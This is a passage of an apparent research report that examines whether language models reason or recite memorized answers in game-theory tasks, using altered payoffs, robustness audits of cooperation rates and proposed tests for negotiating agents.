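Every model did consistently worse on the changed tasks, though usually better than random guessing. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual rules. They describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum.

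A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new rule. The researchers therefore added a much easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number comes after 28. The answer is 30 in base nine and 29 in base ten. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the changed tasks than on the originals.

A similar check for an altered game would be to ask the model what Player 1 gets if both players defect, or which move beats rock under the reversed rules. A model that passes may still stop using the rule. On Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B usually noted the change early in its reasoning but got most of the answers wrong.

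### When a wrong answer isn't recall

The table lists five other reasons why a model might do worse on a changed game, with a way to control for each.

| Other explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic is harder | Rock-Paper-Scissors with one bigger win needs an uneven mix | Change the right answer but keep the arithmetic the same |
| The format leaves no room to calculate | Models may reply only in JSON | Let the model reason first |
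| The wording is unclear | A changed rule looks like a typo | Ask a simple question about the rule, and say that the text has no errors |
| Several answers are acceptable | Stag Hunt has two pure equilibria | State how the other player behaves |
| The model randomizes badly | A model always plays heads in matching pennies | Ask for probabilities, or supply random numbers |

We can test whether familiar words mislead a model by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The action now called "cooperate" earns 6 rather than 4 if the other player "defects", and 2 rather than 1 if the other player "cooperates". It is therefore dominant, and finding this takes the same comparisons as before. If a model solves the original game but not this version, the familiar words must have misled it, since the arithmetic is no harder.

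Foster tested randomizing separately, in a task with no opponent and nothing to win. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a given probability, such as one quarter, and the other letter otherwise. When they reasoned first, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter if the probabilities were unequal. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas following the instruction would have produced about 166 such replies.

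With a random-number tool, the six models' average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. So a model that always plays scissors in an altered Rock-Paper-Scissors may still be able to work out that it should play scissors three fifths of the time.

Showing the models their earlier choices created a different problem. When Gemma 4 made ten choices in a row and had to pick a letter a third of the time, it picked that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Random choices would produce that count in about 12. Three in ten is close to a third, but an opponent who kept count could often predict the last few moves.

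Wording can also change which method a model tries. *Failure to Mix* describes nearly the same asymmetric game once as matching pennies and once as a choice of business position. In the business version, models seemed far less likely to consider the game-theory solution and instead tried to guess what the opponent was thinking.

Even when a model's accuracy falls because a problem is unfamiliar, the model may not be giving a stored answer. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real documents with identically structured questions about invented ones. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower on the invented ones, but the wrong answers rarely repeated the real-world facts. Familiar material seems to make reasoning easier, though nobody has explained how. A researcher who suspects recitation should therefore check whether the wrong answers match the original game's solution, as they did in the reversed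 Rock-Paper-Scissors, where models kept playing moves that would have won under the old rules.

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does in a particular test). Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they do so because they lack control of their hands. In a test that doesn't need hands, they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which shows that they know something about gravity.

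Even with this distinction, a failure can be evidence that an ability is missing, especially once the obvious obstacles are removed. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which was better evidence that he lacked the ability than a failure to speak would have been. Similarly, if a model still gives the original answer to an altered game when it has room to reason, understands the rule and faces a game with a single right answer, recall becomes a much better explanation.

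### When a right answer isn't reasoning

A model can also pass an altered test by undoing the alteration. In one task, Wu and colleagues made the statements in logic problems absurd by replacing words, for example "dogs" with "headphones". They suspect that scores on this task stayed fairly high because models put the original words back and solved the familiar problem. Similarly, a model can recognize that a game of sums is equivalent to tic-tac-toe and play it as tic-tac-toe.

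Reciting a textbook answer is less likely to succeed when a change to the game also changes the correct answer, because a model that treats the game as the original will give the original answer, which is now wrong. But a model can still answer correctly because of an accident in the experiment's design.

In Foster's matching pennies game, Player 1 should choose top half the time when the prize for matching on top is only twice the base amount. Across all the prompts, the models did. But Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 of its replies, and the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. The average was one half because Foster had listed top first in half of the prompts. A researcher who looked only at the average would have credited all of these models with perfect equilibrium play.

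### Would people pass?

People don't always follow game theory either. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had people play a range of games once each. People's choices were close to the theory's prediction in one version of every game, but moved far from it when the payoffs changed.

Foster took his game from this experiment. When the prize for matching on top was eight times the base amount, 96% of people chose top, even though the equilibrium for Player 1 is still an even mix. Foster's models did much the same.

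If the test is whether choices stay the same when the solution does, these people failed it. Yet their choice was sensible. Suppose Player 2 chooses left with probability *q*. In multiples of the base amount, top then pays

8*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 7*q*

on average, and bottom pays

*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 − *q*.

Top is better whenever *q* is above one eighth, so Player 1 has reason to choose it on merely suspecting that Player 2 won't move all the way to the equilibrium. Choosing top could therefore come from good reasoning about a real opponent, or from picking the largest payoff without thinking about the opponent. A single move in a game with a mixed equilibrium can't show which kind of thinking led to it, in people or in models.

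Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, used changes in payoffs to measure how far people reason about each other. Her games connected the players in a ring, so that what each player earned depended on a neighbor's choice. A simpler line of three players shows the idea. Everyone chooses red or blue at the same time:

- Ann earns 10 for red and 5 for blue, whatever the others do.
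- Ben earns 10 if he matches Ann, and otherwise nothing.
- Cal earns 10 if he matches Ben, and otherwise nothing.

All three should choose red. If we swap Ann's two payoffs so that she earns more from blue, she only needs to look at her own payoffs to see that she should switch. Ben's payoffs haven't changed, so he has a reason to switch only if he looks at Ann's and expects her to act on them. Cal has a reason to switch only if he expects Ben to work this out.

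Kneeland found that 93% of people were rational, which in this example means playing well as Ann, and that 71% also believed others were rational, as Ben must. Only 44% also believed that others held that belief, as Cal must, and 22% went at least one step further.

This design would work well for testing language models. Players who only look for their own biggest payoff have no reason to change their choice in Ben's or Cal's position, because their own payoffs stay the same. A player who has memorized an answer to the first version wouldn't change either. The results are also a reason not to set the pass mark too high, since most people would fail a test that required three steps. Some of them may have been able to reason further but doubted that the other players would.

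People did much better than models on riddles whose trick Fascendini and colleagues had removed, but most of those models answered without extended thinking. Comparisons like this can be unfair to either models or people. Firestone recommends giving people the machines' limitations, giving machines the people's limitations, or adapting the task to each. If a test makes models reply only with probabilities, a fair comparison would have people do the same sums without paper.

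### Five criteria

The evidence for strategic reasoning would be strong if a model met five conditions:

1. Its choices change when a change in the payoffs makes a different answer right.
2. Its choices stay the same when a change leaves the right answer the same.
3. Its skill carries over to games it can't have seen.
4. Its errors increase with the difficulty of the calculation, and not with how unfamiliar the game looks.
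5. The calculation it makes is what causes its choice.

The second condition is weak by itself because a model can meet it while ignoring the payoffs. The first is much stronger, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### What ten games can tell us

Suppose a researcher gives a model ten games with two actions each. Each looks like a famous game, but the payoffs have been changed so that the textbook answer is wrong and the other action is right. A model that only recites textbook answers gets none right. A reasoner who gets each game right 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A guesser does so with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The reasoner is therefore about 600 times as likely as the guesser to get a perfect score.

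The advantage shrinks quickly when the model makes mistakes:

| Games right | Reasoner's chance of this score | Guesser's chance of this score | Reasoner's chance divided by guesser's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 0.1% | 613 |
| 9 | 31.5% | 1.0% | 32 |
| 8 | 7.5% | 4.4% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 11.7% | 0.09 |

Suppose a reasoner gets each game right 95% of the time and a guesser gets it right half the time. The reasoner is then only about 1.7 times as likely as the guesser to score eight out of ten, because each mistake makes this ratio 19 times smaller than a correct answer would have. Many of the experiments on altered games ran each pairing of models only a few times, so their results can be just as inconclusive.

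If the ten games had kept their original solutions, the reasoner would still have a 60% chance of getting them all right, and the reciter would be certain to. A perfect score would then be slight evidence that the model is a reciter. Games that keep their solutions can show that a model is guessing, or that it fails when the wording changes, but they can't distinguish a reasoner from a reciter that still recognizes the game.

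A model could also get a perfect score without any calculation on a test made up only of changed games, by treating every game as a trick and giving the opposite of the textbook answer. The models that looked for tricks in plain riddles show that such a habit is possible. Mixing five changed games with five unchanged ones, in random order, solves this problem because a model that always reverses the textbook answer fails the unchanged games. The reciter still fails the changed ones, and the chance of a perfect score is still 60% for the reasoner and one in a thousand for the guesser.

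The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. Ten rewordings of one game are closer to one observation than to ten, because a model that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. If the right action is always listed first, a model that always picks the first action will get every answer right.

A model that neither guesses nor recites could still score well by following a simple rule, which is to choose the action with the higher average payoff, as if the opponent tossed a coin. This rule picks the preferred action in about 79% of all two-by-two games. It would get ten randomly chosen games all right about 9% of the time, so the reasoner would be only about six times more likely to get a perfect score. Testing games in which the rule gives the wrong answer distinguishes the two much faster than adding more random games, because a player who follows the rule then gets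 none right, just like a reciter in a changed game.

Most models probably reason in some games and recite in others. A model that recites in 30% of the changed games and reasons in the rest has about a two-thirds chance of getting any one game right, but less than a 2% chance of getting all ten right. Estimating how often such a model gives the old answer is more useful than classifying it as a reasoner or a reciter.

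### New games that reveal the number of steps

A new game is most informative when different ways of thinking lead to different moves. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that many familiar games lack this property. In one bargaining game that other researchers have used, a player who thinks two steps ahead can make the same offer as one who doesn't think ahead at all.

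In a game inspired by Kneeland's rings, five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for picking exactly 3 less than the neighbor on the left, and 3 extra for picking exactly 7 more than the neighbor on the right.

A player who ignores the others picks 20. A player who expects both neighbors to pick 20 picks 17, which earns 27 points. The next two steps lead to 14 and 11. Against neighbors who pick 11, choosing 18 earns 21 points, while subtracting 3 again and choosing 8 earns 18. The full sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, so every depth of reasoning from zero to nine has its own number, and a model can't find them all by subtracting 3.

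Zhang and Sarkar had four models play a number-picking game and told them how deeply the other players reasoned. DeepSeek v4 Pro picked the right number 87% of the time, Qwen 3.6 27B 86%, Gemma 4 31B 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 41%. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The researchers adapted the game from a published one, so it isn't entirely new, but no textbook contains its sequence.

Sonnet's low score shows why the errors need a closer look. It was within one step of the right depth 98% of the time. In its written reasoning, it mostly calculated each best response correctly and stopped one step too early. It began stopping early once the opponents were beyond the fourth level, about where the researchers switched from describing opponents in ordinary words to giving only their level number. Sonnet may have counted the levels differently, in which case some of its errors come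 from unclear wording.

The models did worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained enough information, accuracy was between 55% and 66% in the ring game and below 3% in a bargaining game. The first experiment therefore shows that the models could carry out a chain of best responses in an unfamiliar game when told how long the chain should be, but not that they would choose the right length themselves.

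### Difficulty and unfamiliarity

Reciting an answer takes no more work when the problem is hard, so a model that recites should make more errors on unfamiliar problems, whereas one that reasons should make more errors on problems that need more calculation. In Wu and colleagues' addition task, adding in base nine is about as hard as adding in base ten, and nine is closer to ten than eight or sixteen is. Yet all four models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers often use, than in bases nine and eleven, which suggests that their errors depended on familiarity.

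GPT-4 also did worse in every base as the numbers grew from two digits to four, which suggests that some of its skill was general. Its accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the others, which the researchers see as a sign of memorization. Memorized sums can't fully explain this, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of these additions have probably never appeared in print. A well-practiced procedure for base ten, which people also have, explains the result better.

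The fourth criterion is too strict when taken literally, because an unfamiliar problem can require more work even from a good reasoner. Wu and colleagues give the example of musicians, who often need two steps instead of one to find a note in an unusual key, because they recall the melody in its usual key and then shift it.

A fairer test is whether the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task closes when the model has enough help or room to reason. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in addition, but a large one remained in bases nine, eleven and sixteen. By contrast, GPT-5.4 played the river version of tic-tac-toe as well as the ordinary one, though it wrote more than four times as much per move. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) tests rare inputs and rare task formats separately, which is useful because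 a model may cope with one and not the other.

### Does it matter how a model gets its answer?

The first four criteria concern only behavior. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavior can't settle whether something is intelligent. He imagined a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts the same way and types the next line. All its replies make sense, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did the thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

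Block's machine is easy to build for small games. A list of 576 answers covers every two-by-two table of ranks, so a perfect score on those tables can't rule it out. The random tables of Nie and colleagues started with a whole number from −9 to 9 in each cell, which allows 130,321 two-by-two tables, about 320 billion three-by-three tables and about 9 × 10³¹ five-by-five tables. No model could store an answer for every five-by-five table, so success on freshly drawn ones would rule out Block's machine in practice, though not shortcuts such as the cautious rule.

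The fifth criterion requires direct evidence about the model's reasoning process. If a researcher changes a payoff in a model's written calculation and the model then chooses differently, the calculation influenced its choice. Zhang and Sarkar found that when models knew their opponents' level, their moves almost always matched what they had written about those opponents, but the study measured only whether the two agreed. Sobotka and colleagues altered models' internal activity, but this had only a weak effect on the models' play.

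We don't usually ask for this kind of evidence from people. Kneeland, for example, used only people's choices to infer how far they reasoned. Always requiring it from models would hold them to a higher standard, but it is worth having when recall could also explain their behavior, as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Is applying a remembered method reasoning?

Some would object that the contrast between recall and reasoning is misleading. Students learn from a textbook how to find a dominant action, and we say they reasoned when they use the method in an exam. A model that learned the same method from the same textbook seems to deserve the same credit.

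Applying a known method to new payoffs is not memorization as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines it. The paper limits the term to near-exact reproduction of text that a system has seen before, and warns against treating every correct recall as memorization. Block also accepts that a machine equipped with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people built them in.

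But some remembered methods involve no reasoning about the game. In another of Block's examples, Jones uses a trick from a comic book to play chess against two grandmasters at once. He copies the first one's opening move against the second, the second one's reply against the first, and so on. This guarantees that he will either draw both games or win one and lose the other, an impressive result against grandmasters. Yet Jones never has to think about the position on the board, and if one of the grandmasters leaves, he has no idea what to play.

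Whether a model is reasoning strategically depends on what its method uses, regardless of where the method came from. Searching a payoff table for best responses counts, even if the model learned the procedure word for word, because it uses the payoffs and takes account of what the other player might do. Following the rule "Defect if this looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma" doesn't count, even when it gives the right answer.

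A model may also know a good method and not use it. In the reversed Rock-Paper-Scissors, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did badly when it answered immediately and well when it reasoned step by step. In Firestone's terms, the model was competent, but its performance depended on the prompt. The higher score is the better guide to what the model can do, but someone who lets a model negotiate for them needs to know whether it will perform at that level.

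## What does this mean for claims that models are rational or cooperative?

Researchers often turn a model's choice in a game into a description of the model. One that defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma is "rational", and one that cooperates is "cooperative". Such labels suggest how the model will behave in other situations, but a single choice in a named game is poor evidence for that, because it has at least three explanations:

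- **Recall.** The model repeats what it has read about the game. This can produce either move, because textbooks recommend defecting in a single round but often praise cooperation in repeated play.
- **A trained disposition.** Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to make them helpful and agreeable. A model may have learned to cooperate in general, whatever the payoffs.
- **Calculation.** The model works out which action best serves its goal. In the standard game, that means defecting if it wants the highest score for itself, and cooperating if it wants the highest total for both players.

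### A bonus that separates the explanations

Suppose we take the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report and give each player 6 extra points whenever the other player defects:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 4, 4 | 7, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 7 | 8, 8 |

Defection is still dominant, as it was with the similar bonus discussed earlier, but mutual defection now gives each player 8, while mutual cooperation still gives each 4. The combined score is 8 if both cooperate, 13 if one defects and 16 if both do, so a player who cooperated for the common good should now defect. A player who chooses "cooperate" only out of habit will keep choosing it.

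This bonus doesn't expose a player who always recites "defect", since defecting is right for every goal considered here. For that we need another version, in which players get 3 extra points for cooperating themselves. Cooperation is then dominant, and it also gives the higher total. Together, the three games separate four kinds of player:

| Player | Original game | 6 extra if the other defects | 3 extra for cooperating |
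|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates its own best score | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Calculates the best total | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Always says "defect" | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| Always says "cooperate" | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Four of the models that Georgousis and colleagues tested cooperated with copies of themselves in nearly every round, under both Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt payoffs. This fits both the second and last rows, because mutual cooperation gives the highest total in both games.

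The three games can't show where a fixed habit came from. A model might always cooperate because it memorized advice about repeated games or because its later training rewarded agreeable answers. Comparing the model with a copy saved before that later training would help distinguish these explanations.

Economists sometimes describe such habits as preferences. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fitted a formula to GPT-4o's choices, with separate weights for a player's dislike of earning more than the other player and dislike of earning less. GPT-4o's weight for earning more was large, but its weight for earning less was smaller than people's (0.04 compared with 0.16).

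A player who really had those preferences would respond to the bonus. In the original game, defecting against a cooperator puts a player 5 points ahead, 6 to 1. If each point of that lead feels like a loss of more than 0.4 points, it is better to cooperate and get 4. With the bonus, defecting leaves the player behind, 6 to 7, so the player has no lead to dislike and should defect. But the paper reports that GPT-4o responded little to changes in payoffs and may have been following a fixed rule, so the fitted preferences summarize its choices without explaining them.

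### Do different playing styles show reasoning?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* that models reason about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They ran seven tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well got more places in the next phase. The models were told the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the earlier moves and the chance that the match would end after each round. The models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short explanation for each.

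The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated in the main tournaments.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the last of these tournaments, Gemini went from holding 2 of the 24 places to holding 16, while GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in a separate tournament, was the most forgiving. After an opponent defected against it, it cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini.

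Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than reciting, because they handled new situations and played in distinct styles even though they had presumably all been trained on the same research. They also point out that the models discussed the opponent and the likely length of the match in their explanations, and that this reasoning was consistent with their moves.

The argument from styles is the weakest, because differences in training could produce different habits even in models that had read the same research. Later evidence fits this explanation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* compared 25 models from seven developers, using neutral labels for the actions. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and a model's developer helped predict its rate. But different goals or reasoning could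 also produce this variation, so a distinct style doesn't favor any one explanation.

Playing well against new opponents doesn't require reasoning, since even a simple rule like tit-for-tat often does well against them. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models performed at least as well as the best of 240 classic strategies in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but adapted less well than people when the environment changed.

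GPT-4o mini may have followed a simple rule of this kind. Its 96% cooperation rate, which Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret as a collapse into unconditional cooperation, came from matches with a 75% chance of ending after each round. These matches last 1.33 rounds on average, so about three quarters of all moves are opening moves. A player who always opens by cooperating and retaliates later will cooperate more often in shorter matches without changing its strategy.

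Gemini's change is much better evidence, because no fixed habit of cooperating or defecting could produce it. It was also the right change. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. If the game has a 75% chance of ending after each round, cooperating throughout earns 3 × 1.33 = 4 points on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and an average of 0.33 after that, or 5.33 in total. With a 25% chance, cooperating earns an average of 12 and defecting earns 8.

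Gemini must have used the stated chance of ending, but it could have combined it with a textbook rule, such as "defect when the future is short". All seven tournaments used the same payoffs, so their results can't rule this out. A test could lower the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 3.5 and tell the model that its opponent plays tit-for-tat. Even with a 75% chance of ending, cooperating would then earn 4 points on average and defecting 3.83. A model that calculates should cooperate, while one that follows the rule will defect.

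One of Gemini's mistakes suggests that it did some calculation. In the 75% tournament, it once wrote that the match would last four rounds on average, which would be correct for a 25% chance of ending, and it cooperated. This was the only time in the coded sample from that tournament that it mentioned the match's length and still cooperated. Payne and Alloui-Cros reasonably take this as evidence that the written reasoning affected the move. But in the same explanation Gemini also praised tit-for-tat's record in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so it seems to have combined a calculation with something it remembered.

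### Do models cooperate more when the stakes are higher?

In January 2026, Han and colleagues reported that models became more cooperative as the stakes rose. They multiplied all the penalties in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, and matched each model's moves to the classic strategy they most resembled. Across Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, the share of players that seemed to always defect fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. An evolutionary model predicted the opposite trend, with 97% of players always defecting at the highest stakes.

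They inferred that something other than the payoffs was influencing the models, and suggested training for agreeable behavior, human habits in the training text, and associations in the prompt. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

The evolutionary prediction is also easy to misread. Multiplying the payoffs doesn't change anyone's best response, so why would it change the prediction? The reason is that players in the evolutionary model copy others who earn more, and they copy more reliably when the difference is larger. If another player earns *d* points more per round, the chance of copying them is

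1 / (1 + e^(−0.1*d*)).

A difference of 4 points gives a 60% chance. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 raises the difference to 40 points and the chance to 98%. The prediction therefore describes how a population of imitators changes over time. A single player who doesn't follow it isn't necessarily irrational or generous.

The January version also called models like GPT-4o "essentially rational agents" because their play changed with the stakes, and described Mistral as stubborn because its play hardly changed. But in theory, rational play is the same whatever the stakes, so Mistral's stable play was closer to rational, though a model that ignored the payoffs would be just as stable.

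The version accepted for publication, with five newer models and ten scales, no longer supports a general rise in cooperation. Cooperation often rose in some models and fell in others, and Grok accounted for much of the overall effect. The researchers also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told they were cooperative. Han and colleagues now conclude that cooperation rates shouldn't be treated as fixed traits of a model.

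### How much does the wording matter?

Two audits from 2026 tested whether cooperation rates stay the same when the presentation changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play 30 ten-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma in each condition. They gave both players a short description of their role, written as a paragraph, a list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list.

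The researchers also varied how they described the game and how they formatted the record of earlier rounds. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each change produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the role description | 75 | 78 | 36 | 8 |
| Description of the game | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
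| Format of the record | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |

The format of the record mattered least, and its effect was statistically clear only for GPT-5.2. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model saw, from 0 to 80, and found that the effect depended on the model and the game. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without reasoning, cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma however many past rounds it saw.

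The effect of the role description reflects wording as well as format. The paragraph told players to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list had a separate line, "Stay strategic and competitive", which a model could read as an instruction to beat the other player. One of the game descriptions also misleadingly called cooperating "safer", although a cooperator can get 0 points and a defector always gets at least 1. Still, the payoffs and the stated goal of earning the most points were the same throughout, so a model that relied on them would have been much less affected.

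The same change from paragraph to list also had a larger effect when GPT-5.2 played against a copy of itself, moving its cooperation by 75 points, compared with an average of 27 against four scripted opponents. Retaliation can explain this. If each copy has a 10% chance of defecting in any round, and one defection ends cooperation for good, only about 35% of pairs will still be cooperating after five rounds. A small difference in how often a model defects first can therefore become a large difference in the cooperation rate.

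In the other audit, Bin Tareaf tested twelve open models in five games. Presenting the same information differently changed behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the content, such as by assigning a new role or using moral language, did so in 56 of 111. Still, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

Audits can also contain errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) described a bluffing game in three ways and at first reported bluffing rates of zero for the two reworded versions, because the analysis had mistakenly recorded missing data as 0. After the correction, wording still had the largest effect the study measured, but the descriptions weren't fully equivalent because only one used the word "bluff".

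Testing many wordings reduces the risk that one odd phrase determines the result. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) used 40 alternative versions of each game with the same actions and payoffs. With 40 versions, a researcher can report a model's average cooperation and how much it varies across versions.

### Can models stand in for human players?

Some researchers use models in place of people in experiments because models are cheap and don't get tired. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reviews the case for this. In one comparison it describes, a randomly chosen model answer matched, on average, more people's answers than a randomly chosen human answer did.

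A model can pass this test by being more uniform than people are, so passing is not strong evidence that it resembles them. Suppose 60% of people cooperate and 40% defect. A randomly chosen person's choice matches, on average, 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of people's choices. A model that always cooperates matches 60%, although it shows none of the variety found in people.

Models also differ from people on average. According to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), they divide money more fairly, cooperate more in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and play closer to equilibrium in a number-guessing game. More capable models may be worse substitutes for people, since *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) cites evidence that stronger reasoners make choices closer to the theoretical optimum than to human behavior.

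A match with human results could also come from recall, because the published experiments may be in the training data. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) left out the game's name and called the actions "blue" and "yellow" to reduce this risk. Five small open models played 100 rounds, either with a fixed partner or after being told that their partner would keep changing.

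In the human experiment used for comparison, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. The drop makes sense because a player can't build trust with someone who is about to leave. None of the models showed a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

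These models didn't reproduce the human pattern, but it isn't clear that they were being cooperative. The prompt listed blue, the cooperative action, first, so a model that always picked the first option would look exactly like Qwen 2.5. The study doesn't report swapping the colors. It also had no version that named the game, so we can't tell whether hiding the name made any difference.

A model's average can match people's at first for the wrong reasons. In Bin Tareaf's study, players could contribute to a shared pool that benefited the whole group. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none did by the end. A researcher who stopped after one round would have concluded that most of these models behaved like people.

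### What can a researcher claim from a named game?

A researcher who has tested a model only on the standard Prisoner's Dilemma can report how often it cooperated under a particular prompt and settings. The result can also suggest ideas to test, but it doesn't show that the model is rational or cooperative.

Calling a model rational requires evidence that its choices follow the payoffs and a stated goal, which means meeting at least the first two criteria in the previous section. Calling it cooperative requires evidence that it gives up its own points when this helps others and stops when it no longer helps, which the 6-point bonus tests.

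In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose that stronger claims require stronger checks. Researchers exploring an idea should at least check that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model. Researchers explaining why cooperation arises should vary the parts of the design that could produce it, and policy advice needs the most checking. Ye, Cao and colleagues acknowledge the objection that all research methods are sensitive to such choices, but reply that other fields have standard ways to check for this.

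### What to test before a model negotiates for you

Someone deploying a negotiating agent doesn't need to settle whether it reasons or recalls. They need to know whether it will make good deals in their own situation, and they can test that directly. For an agent that buys parts from suppliers, the tests might look like this:

| What to change | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The future | A single order, then a supplier needed for ten years | Care more about the relationship in the second case |
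| The alternative | Another supplier offers the same part for $40 | Refuse to pay more than $40 |
| The units | Prices in cents, dollars or thousands of dollars | Agree to the same deals |
| The presentation | Instructions as a paragraph or a list, with options in a different order | Agree to the same deals |
| The other side | A stubborn, generous or dishonest supplier, or a copy of the agent | Adapt without being easy to exploit |

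The second test resembles Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game, which most of the models handled badly. The tests should cover whole negotiations, because an early difference can grow as the two sides respond to each other.

An agent's behavior also depends on the information it sees. *GT-HarmBench* found that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario pushed models toward self-interested play. An agent that seems considerate in a conversation may therefore bargain harder once it sees a table of profits. Whoever deploys it should test it with the documents it will have in use, specify how much the supplier's interests should count, and repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change.
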